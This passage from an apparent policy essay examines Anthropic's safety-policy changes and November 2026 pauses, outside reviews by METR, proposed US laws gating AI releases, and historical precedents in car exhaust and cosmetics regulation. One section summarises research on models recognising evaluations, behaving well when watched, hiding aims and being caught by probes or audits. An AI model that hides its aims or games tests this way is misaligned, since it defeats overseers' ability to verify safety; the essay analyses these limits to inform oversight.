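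The best-known attack, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic went public. It accuses the company of using safety as a brand while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety led the effort and announced it in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, but also Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting AI to go faster. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed and that the share sale raised more than $81 billion.

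"Weakened" is a fair description of the rules for future models. "Quietly" is harder to defend, because Anthropic announced the rewrite in a long post that listed what had gone wrong. The promise had not yet forced Anthropic to stop. The company wrote in February that the situation of one developer pausing while others pressed ahead had "not yet arisen", though it looked likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected that keeping it would become hard. Whether that is better or worse than breaking it under pressure depends on what one thinks the promise was for. If it was meant to bind the company when stopping became hard, removing it just beforehand defeated the purpose.

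Anthropic argues in its defence that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If one company stops and the others do not, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier.

Even if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, this argument works only if its presence also reduces their risk by more than the risk it adds. Suppose that Anthropic's next model would carry a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, and that a careless rival's model would carry 3 percent if Anthropic had dropped out. The world faces a 3 percent risk if Anthropic pauses, and roughly 1 percent plus whatever the rival's risk then is if it carries on. Carrying on is therefore safer only if Anthropic's presence brings the rival's risk below 2 percent.

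There is some evidence that Anthropic's 2023 policy influenced others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union have since required developers to publish such frameworks. Amodei calls this influence a "race to the top". He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice.

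But this kind of influence can also do harm, and Williams and Freund worry that other companies will cite the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate", so raising rivals to that level isn't worth drawing them into a faster race. Nobody has measured how much this influence helps or harms, and the defence depends on which effect is larger.

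Williams and Freund viewed the rewrite rather negatively at first but became more favourable as they studied it. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would give it a reason to argue that each new model added little risk even when that was false. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer more transparency. They prefer the last option. They had already thought a pause unlikely, so they saw less to lose than many critics did.

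They also say the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would bring expensive safeguards or even a pause. This matters more when the tests are ambiguous, because an honest company and an evasive one could both report from the same results that the threshold had not clearly been reached. But this incentive is as much a reason to give the decision to someone else as to remove the pause. Williams and Freund point out that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should by its own logic be pushing harder for regulation. They also think it could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

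### The pauses of November 2026

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November, he reported in the second part of the essay that Anthropic had delayed the general release, full internal use and training of new models.

Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. This is a prohibited-until rule of the old kind, applied to the same technology that Anthropic had built for ASL-3. The milestone had moved because the models had improved. A classifier good enough to guard one model may be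 too weak for the next, which can do more harm with each answer that gets through.

Improving a classifier is harder than making it stricter. Suppose that one request in a million is for help with a weapon, and that a classifier catches 99 percent of these while wrongly blocking one harmless request in a thousand. Out of a million requests, it will probably block the dangerous one and about a thousand harmless ones. Anthropic can catch more dangerous requests by making the classifier stricter, but it will then also block more chemistry students and security engineers. It made roughly this trade in September with its safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a "temporarily wider safety margin" while staff worked on reducing false alarms. A full standard for release would therefore need at least one number for missed dangers and one for false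 alarms, but Amodei's announcement of the pause gave neither.

Johnson reports that Anthropic limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

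Anthropic, the company that wanted permission to deploy, funded the safety work itself by assigning staff to it to support the training delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

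Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled the training delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop later ones, which Lifland expects to matter more if the company keeps doing it. The delay still gives Anthropic six weeks to work on security, which was its other purpose, but the forecast suggests that it set back the company's progress by well under six weeks. Investors seem to have been untroubled, and the company's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened.

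The pauses weaken the charge that Anthropic would never stop without a rule. They also show that removing the rule let the company choose when to pause and what to pause, and end each pause when it likes. Amodei said the training delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

### Who decides what is good enough

Anthropic says in its 2026 policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate. Version 3.0 required outside review only in narrow circumstances. As Williams and Freund read it, the model had to be "highly capable", a very high bar, and Anthropic had to have significantly redacted its report. Otherwise, they wrote, the company would be "grading its own homework". Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company,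 has been able to request a review and approve the reviewer.

The most useful outside checks so far have come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and the risks they pose. In August 2026 Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. Its eight main claims include that the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment throughout a model would very likely have been noticed. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

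METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) in October. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

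This conclusion is reassuring, but it will not hold for long. If a model is safe because it is not capable enough to do great harm, each more capable model will be less safe. To keep releasing better models, a company will need to base its argument on its safeguards or on the model's aims, which are the parts METR found weak.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The review is more credible because it is critical, but a certifier is not independent if the regulated party can suppress its findings.

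METR got much more access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold. Readers can check little of the reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but the public then has to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

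Better access would not give outside evaluators the tests they lack. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of outside groups "verifying" safety, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Lifland similarly thinks that contested judgement calls about blocking a model are unavoidable for now, but would still prefer that a government, rather than the companies, make them. METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now have evaluators inside Anthropic with access much like an employee's. They can assess the evidence, but Anthropic still decides whether to release a model. Amodei wants legislation that would let the government block a release.

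## United States bills that tie release to tests still being developed

No US federal law requires anyone to evaluate the risks of an AI model before release, according to the summary of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal from December 2026. Members of Congress, campaigners and Amodei have proposed laws that would require this. Most of these proposals call for tests, but few clearly bar a company from releasing a model until it passes them.

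### Taking part without having to pass

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). It would give the Department of Energy 90 days from enactment to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold as in Belfield's proposal. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department requested, which could include code, training data and model weights. A company that refused could not deploy its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

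The department would run classified tests, with testers as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and give each developer a formal report on the risks. The bill sets no pass mark, so a company could cooperate fully, receive an alarming report and release its model the next day. The bill therefore requires only that companies take part in testing, and this is a fairly weak rule because customers and insurers might never see the results of classified tests.

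There is a decent reason to leave out the pass mark, since choosing a threshold after a year of testing is probably better than guessing one beforehand. The bill's stated purpose is to supply Congress with data, and the department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which might include certification and licensing. But Congress would have to pass a second law before a bad result could stop a release.

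The bill could also require companies to join a programme that does not exist. The duty to participate has no start date, so it would apparently apply from enactment, up to 90 days before there was a programme to join. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the ban on non-participants would not end with it. A court would probably not punish a company for failing to join a non-existent programme, though a cautious company might delay a release anyway. The senators introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee the same day.

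### Verifiers who bring their own methods

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a market of independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI developers under a government licence. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a verifier.

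Each applicant for a licence, rather than the government, would propose the benchmarks and methods for its tests, along with a plan for keeping them up to date. The Under Secretary would then have to find that every element of the plan was adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assessed reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It could come from help with weapons, from certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or from a model evading control.

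So the bill has a pass mark, but nobody knows how to apply it. Suppose a model might cause a disaster costing $100 billion. If the chance is one in a thousand, the expected loss is $100 million, which a popular model's benefits could easily exceed. If the chance is one in ten, the expected loss is $10 billion, and the answer might well change. A verifier would have to tell these two cases apart, and there is no established way to do that for a risk such as loss of control.

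Under section 5, a company could release a model without waiting for the verifier's assessment. The verifier would assess the company continuously and report at least every six months. A large developer would need a current registration with the Under Secretary before releasing a model, and would have to publish a report on the model no later than its release. The report would include the results of any risk assessments the company had carried out under its own framework. If the verifier later found a serious weakness, it would recommend corrections, and the company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do. The Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrections compulsory, but the bill itself does not forbid a release while a weakness remains.

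The duty to hire a verifier might also never begin. It takes effect up to a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an organisation with the capacity to take on work. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules but no deadline for granting a licence, so the duty never takes effect if no applicant qualifies. This is an allowed-until rule, and its high standard for verifiers makes that outcome more likely. Read literally, the standard might disqualify every applicant today, because no current method can ensure that a frontier model's risks are acceptable. In that case, an Under Secretary who applied the standard strictly would bring about less verification than one who applied it leniently.

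Large developers would still have to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. But the auditor would not judge whether the frameworks were any good, which is the verifier's job, so a company that followed a weak framework could still pass the audit.

The bill would also stop states from filling the gap with their own verification requirements for developers, whether or not anyone gets a licence. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that the draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling". The override in the July bill has no end date, but the sponsors had narrowed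 it over seven weeks of consultation, according to Capitol Releases, and the advocacy group Public Knowledge moved from opposing the draft to endorsing the bill.

The bill does account for tests going out of date by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if advances in technology make its methods obsolete. Methods could become obsolete quickly if, for example, models learned to recognise the verifier's tests. The bill contains no instructions for developers if the only licensed verifier loses its licence. The definition of a frontier model could also go out of date as training becomes more efficient, because the Under Secretary may raise the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations but not lower it.

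LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9925, with three sponsors from each party. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and to add rules on containing models. He was responding to an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face.

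### Proposals that could stop a release

Only one provision of the FRONTIER Act could keep a model off the market. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier who found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. Uncertainty would favour the company, because the model would stay in use unless the government could show that the danger was both catastrophic and imminent.

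The AI Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security, which could order companies to shut down or slow models that the government considered too dangerous. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, planned to introduce the bill on 23 July 2026. Companies would also have to build the technical means to suspend their systems, which is useful even without good tests because it lets people act on a danger that testers missed.

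In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the draft would also give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps.

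A duty of care works better than a pass mark when tests are missing, since a court can ask what a careful developer would have done. But if nobody knows how to test for some danger, a company can argue that it was reasonable not to. When Stan wrote in mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and were still disputing who should run the tests. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. The top Democrat on his committee then published a separate framework for catastrophic risks, which Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes as comprehensive.

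Amodei made his own proposal in June 2026. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to airliners and wants the government to treat them much as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. A government agency or an authorised private body would test each model above a computing threshold for four risks:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control
- automated AI research that could accelerate the other three

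The government could then block or deter the release of a model with unacceptable risks. This goes further than the FRONTIER Act, because a bad test result could stop a release even if nobody had shown that a catastrophe was imminent. But the comparison with aircraft makes the tests sound more developed than they are. Engineers can load a wing until it breaks and measure the force it took, but nobody has an equivalent test for loss of control.

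By November, Amodei had broadened the proposal to five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems with little human involvement), and pacing the frontier. The last two would slow development regardless of test results, which would help if tests keep falling behind models. The principles are an outline for legislation, and Amodei is an executive at one of the companies it would regulate.

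The Future of Life Institute published a stricter proposal on 4 December 2026. It would require independent safety testing before anyone used or deployed the systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones outright. This appears to prohibit the other systems until they pass testing, but the summary does not specify who would certify them or what standard they would have to meet.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would ban developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has clear rules and processes for reviewing models. A company that violated either prohibition would face the "corporate death penalty", and a person could face up to 20 years in prison.

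*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the ban on superintelligence would be permanent, so it has no milestone. The pause has an administrative one. A department can write rules and set up a review process without knowing how to detect a model's hidden aims, so the pause might end long before the science is ready. It might also last for years if Congress failed to fund the agency.

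The bill's definition of superintelligence could also cause problems, because it includes AI that can match human performance across "a broad range" of tasks. In the Statement on Superintelligence, the term meant AI that outperforms all humans at nearly everything. Someone could plausibly argue that existing models already meet the bill's definition. Barrett reports that lawmakers unveiled the bill on 23 September 2026. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a similar effort in Britain.

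| Proposal | Could a bad test result stop a release? | What happens if nobody has an adequate test? |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No | Developers take part in testing and may release |
| FRONTIER Act | Only through an emergency order | Release continues, and the duty to hire a verifier may never begin |
| AI Kill Switch Act | If the government orders a shutdown | Release continues unless the government acts |
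| Senate draft | Yes, subject to a court challenge | Undecided in September 2026 |
| Amodei's June proposal | Yes, for four risks | Unspecified |
| AI Threat Prevention Act | Apparently | Unspecified in the summary |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence is banned regardless | The pause can still end once the agency has rules and review processes |

### What good behaviour in a test proves

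Several of these proposals depend on detecting what a model is trying to do. The Hawley–Blumenthal programme would collect data on the likelihood of "scheming behavior", which includes a model hiding its true capabilities and objectives. Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would have to consider whether a model might evade control, and Amodei's tests would cover the same danger. Most evidence on such questions now comes from behavioural tests, in which someone gives the model a task and watches what it does.

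Behavioural tests are good at showing that a model has a capability, such as breaking into well-defended computers. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability, because a better prompt might have worked or the model might have held back. Testers can reduce this doubt by trying hard to get the model's best performance, but they cannot remove it.

Hidden aims are much harder to test for. A model that aims to be helpful will behave well in the test, but so will a model that has a different aim and can work out that it must behave well to be released. Testers cannot tell the two apart from the result, however carefully they record it.

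Even without deception, a clean test record supports only a modest claim. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent trials, testers can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 similar cases. That limit applies only to cases like those in the test, and a service that handles a million of them a day could still see up to 1,000 failures.

Passing a test is even weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise tests. Suppose testers think there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a dangerous hidden aim. Their test would expose such a model nine times out of ten if it believed the situation was real, and a harmless model always passes. If the model cannot recognise tests, a pass reduces the 10 percent to about 1 percent. If the model recognises 80 percent of tests and behaves well in those, a pass reduces it only to about 8 percent. Ten passes would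 reduce it to about 1.5 percent if the model recognised each test independently of the others. But tests often share the features that give them away, so a model that recognises one will probably recognise the others.

Models can already distinguish tests from real use fairly well. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. That model is now old, and Bengio and colleagues found that models were improving at this.

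Recognising a test matters only if it changes how a model behaves, and there is evidence that it does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against scheming before it acted. The rate of covert actions, such as secretly withholding information, fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent across their tests. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions. The researchers could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement, so a regulator who saw only the 0.4 percent figure would be too reassured.

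Access to a model's weights and training data should help evaluators. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the aim was. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the aim. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. One failure is weak evidence, and the planted aim left traces in the training data, which may have made it easier to find than a naturally acquired one. Still, the experiment supports giving evaluators more than the ability to talk to a model. Both bills are stronger on access than on testing standards. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the government demand weights and training data, and the FRONTIER Act would give verifiers access to the systems and records they reasonably needed.

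Researchers can also use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tested probes on a version of Meta's Llama model in situations such as concealing insider trading. When they set the probe to raise a false alarm on 1 percent of ordinary conversations, it detected 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive responses. They still judged this performance insufficient as a robust defence.

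A probe needs examples to learn from. Researchers can instruct a model to lie and record what happens inside it, but they have few, if any, confirmed examples of a model that acquired an aim by itself and hid it for a long time. A probe trained on instructed lies may not recognise this kind of concealment. A model waiting for a later opportunity might also make no false statements during the test, so the probe would have no lie to detect.

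Current tests could probably support a law that restricts models with particular dangerous abilities, but not one that requires proof that a model has no hidden aims. A law could instead require evidence for the weaker claim that a model could not do great harm even if its aims were bad, because it lacks the ability or because its developer's controls would stop it. METR relied mostly on lack of ability when it reviewed Anthropic, but that argument weakens as models improve.

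The FRONTIER Act includes no research funding, so would-be verifiers would have to develop better tests at their own expense, in the hope of winning a few large customers. Rep. Brad Sherman's *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* would pay for some of this research through federal grants and a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Sherman argues that the government must fund it because AI companies have no interest in doing so. He overstates this, since Anthropic and OpenAI do fund such research. But under the FRONTIER Act the largest developers would gain little from helping a verifier to qualify, because its licence would start the countdown to a new duty for them.

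### Politics, capture and delay

An administration with the power to block models could use it to punish companies, for example by holding up a model because it disliked the developer's politics and claiming the reason was safety. This risk is greatest when the tests are ambiguous, because almost any decision can then be defended. In June, Amodei proposed to address it by limiting the power to the four named risks and adding protections against favouritism.

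Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order must include criteria for ending it, and the Secretary must lift the order once they are met. A company can demand a hearing, where the government must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding, and the company can challenge the order in a federal court in Washington. These orders would be the only way for anyone in the government, including the president, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

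These protections are good against a long political ban but weaker against a short one. The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days and does not need a technical assessment. Until a final order replaces it, courts can hear only constitutional claims against it. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", and 45 days is slightly longer. The risk of a short political ban may be impossible to remove entirely, because the government needs to act quickly in an emergency.

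The opposite worry is that developers will capture their verifiers. A developer that chooses its own verifier will be tempted to choose a lenient one, and a verifier with very few possible customers cannot easily afford to lose any. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to show that they are independent of the industry. They would have to send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not suppress it, whereas Anthropic could have suppressed METR's review. The Under Secretary could also order another assessment to check the findings.

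A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a reason to report too many problems, which may partly offset the temptation to please their customers. But the penalty works only if someone discovers the failure. The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless they commit wilful misconduct, so an incompetent verifier would risk little more than its licence.

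The government could do the testing itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that this might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier companies. That seems right for now, though it would concentrate power that those who fear political interference want to spread out.

The institute was reviewing a proposed framework that limits delay by setting a deadline. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, would have to evaluate each model before release. It could not block a model, and if it missed the deadline, the developer could release it anyway. The institute points out that the strength of such a requirement depends on the agency's capacity to keep up. A company would have some reason to submit its model at a busy time, and Congress could weaken the rule by cutting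 the agency's budget.

If the rule instead kept a model off the market when testers missed their deadline, much as a missed deadline would have stopped dumping under the hazardous-waste law of 1984, companies would have a strong reason to help the testers finish. But it would also block a harmless model whenever the testers were short of staff or admitted that they did not know how to test it.

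## Rules that take effect only once a method exists: car exhausts, cosmetics and the EU AI Act

Governments have used allowed-until rules before, so there is some evidence of how companies behave when a duty does not apply until a method exists. California passed one for car exhausts in 1960. The European Union (EU) passed one for cosmetics in 1993, and in November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a version for the EU's law on AI. In all three cases, the companies that would have to comply could put off the cost of doing so until the method was ready. They also employed many of the people best able to develop that method.

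### California's exhaust law

Car exhaust caused much of the smog over Los Angeles. In December 1959 California's health department limited exhaust to 275 parts per million of hydrocarbons, which are mostly unburned fuel, and 1.5 percent carbon monoxide. Carmakers did not yet sell anything that could meet these limits.

The 1960 law created a state board, the Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board, to test control devices. Once the board had certified at least two, new cars would have to carry one about a year later. Lawmakers required two so that no supplier would have a monopoly, although this also made the duty harder to trigger. The board was reasonably independent of the industry. One of its early reports describes nine members appointed by the governor and the directors of four state departments. But the law set no date by which the duty had to begin, so if no device passed, carmakers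 could go on selling cars without one.

The carmakers were already studying exhaust together through a joint programme that their trade body, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, had run since 1953. In 1955 its members agreed to license pollution-control patents to one another without royalties. Cooperating was reasonable because clean exhaust did little to sell a car, so a company working alone had little reason to pay for developing it, and sharing saved several companies from paying for the same research. The federal government had encouraged them to work together, as Time's *Autos* noted.

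But the agreement also took away the reward for being first. A company that invented a good device would have to give it to its rivals, so those that invented nothing would not fall behind. California's law then gave all the companies a reason to want no device invented, because a certified device would add to the cost of every car they sold in the state.

Anyone could submit a device. Resolutions of the Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board record an application in February 1961 from Arvin Industries and Universal Oil Products, and another that May from W. R. Grace and Norris-Thermador, none of which made cars. California had 7.2 million cars, and Time reported that four independent manufacturers spent about $20 million to capture this market.

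The board approved four devices in mid-1964, more than three years after the first application. The makers also included American Machine and Foundry with Chromalloy, and Walker Manufacturing with American Cyanamid, according to Commercial Motor's *Exhaust-purifiers to be Compulsory in California*. The Chromalloy device was an afterburner, which burned off the unburned fuel with a flame. The other three passed the exhaust over a catalyst that made the fuel burn at a lower temperature. The approvals made exhaust controls compulsory from the 1966 model year.

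In March 1964 the carmakers told California that they could not have exhaust controls ready before the 1967 models. In August, about two months after the Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board's decision, they announced that they would fit their own systems to the 1966 models. Chrysler adjusted the carburettor and ignition to burn fuel more completely. The other large companies mostly pumped air into the hot exhaust as it left the engine, to keep it burning. The deadline then stayed in place, and the board's resolutions record that it certified systems for the 1966 and 1967 models.

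The independent firms broke the deadlock but got very little for it. They showed that engineers could meet the standard, which pushed the carmakers into producing their own systems instead of buying anyone else's. The public benefited this time, but an investor who remembered what happened would be much less willing to fund the next device. A government that relies on outsiders should therefore probably find a way to pay them even if the regulated companies then copy or overtake them.

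California's test also left out nitrogen oxides, another ingredient of smog. Some of the changes carmakers made to meet the standard for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide increased nitrogen oxide emissions, which California had to regulate later.

The FRONTIER Act partly resembles California's exhaust rules, because an outside verifier could trigger the developers' duties by winning a licence. But the outsiders in California had an easier job. They knew which gases they had to reduce and by how much, whereas a prospective AI verifier would also have to invent the measurement.

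### What the 1969 antitrust case established

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*, the court's opinion on the settlement, describes the charge as a conspiracy to eliminate competition in researching, developing, making and installing pollution controls. It says the alleged conspiracy also covered buying patents from others. If the carmakers had agreed on how to buy patents, an independent inventor with a good device could not play one carmaker off against another.

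The government alleged that the companies had been "hindering and delaying" controls since 1953. It also claimed that in 1964 the carmakers had agreed to delay controls until the 1967 models, when they could have fitted them to the 1966 models.

These claims never went to trial. After eight months of negotiation, the two sides agreed on a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. The companies admitted no guilt and paid no fines. The decree prohibited them from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in March 1970. In a 1973 ruling on private lawsuits, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, a court remarked that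 the decree had "effectively proscribed" the conduct at issue, though the decree did not establish that the conduct had occurred.

Some evidence points the other way. The state board's resolutions record that General Motors had "actively cooperated" with California's programme, and credit Ford similarly. But a company can cooperate with a regulator's tests and still deliberately delay a product, so this does not settle the matter either.

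The companies pooled their patents, gave the state a date, and then beat it by a year once the alternative was to put another firm's device on their cars. That much is well established, but a conspiracy is not. The companies may have been stalling, or they may have sincerely preferred a slower, cheaper schedule and accepted a rushed one when the alternative got worse. Either way, their March 1964 estimate was a poor guide to what was technically possible, and California could find this out only because somebody else had built a device.

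### Cosmetics and the date that kept moving

In 1993 the EU decided to ban the sale of cosmetics whose ingredients had been tested on animals, although there was not yet a way to show that an ingredient was safe without using animals. The ban was to start in 1998, but the Commission could postpone it if scientists had not shown that enough alternative tests gave reliable and relevant results. The Commission postponed it to 2000 and then to 2002.

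The rule allowed the sale of cosmetics tested on animals until a 1998 deadline, but the deadline had little effect because failing to develop alternatives by then was itself a reason to postpone it. Companies could gain more time without obstructing anything, simply by letting toxicology proceed at its usual pace. The European Commission's *Communication on the animal testing and marketing ban* (2013) acknowledges that the 1998 deadline had been set "without being based on a scientific estimation" of when a full set of alternatives would exist.

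A new directive in 2003 removed the condition and set dates that applied whether or not the alternatives were ready:

- From 2004, nobody could test finished cosmetics on animals in the EU.
- From March 2009, nobody could test cosmetic ingredients on animals in the EU, and companies could not sell cosmetics that relied on most kinds of new animal test, wherever the test took place.
- From March 2013, the ban on sales also covered the five hardest kinds of test. These looked for toxicity from repeated doses, skin allergy, cancer, harm to reproduction, and the way the body absorbs and gets rid of a substance.

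The ban took effect in 2009, before full replacements existed for all the tests it covered. In a report on the alternatives, the European Commission (2011) listed full replacements for tests of skin corrosion, skin irritation, absorption through the skin and reactions to light, but only partial ones for eye irritation, acute toxicity and genetic damage. By 2013 the Commission had seen no major negative effects from the ban.

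The five remaining tests were harder to replace. Cells in a dish can show fairly quickly whether a chemical burns skin, but the effect of months of small doses on a liver is not easily tested that way. Even for skin allergy, no single new method was enough. One measured whether a chemical binds to proteins, another measured how skin cells respond, and a third used cells that behave like part of the immune system. The Commission called these "mosaic pieces" of a testing strategy that researchers still had to assemble. It concluded that a full safety assessment without animals was not yet possible and "in some respects is not even close".

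### Why the Commission kept the 2013 date

The Commission considered postponing the ban again, or letting companies apply for exemptions for ingredients with large benefits, but rejected both options. Parliament and the member states had chosen the date knowing that alternative tests might not be ready, so the Commission thought another delay would go against a political decision. It also feared that a delay would weaken the determination to develop new tests. Exemptions would mostly have helped large manufacturers, which could afford to gather the evidence, and the Commission would have had to decide what counted as a significant benefit without objective criteria.

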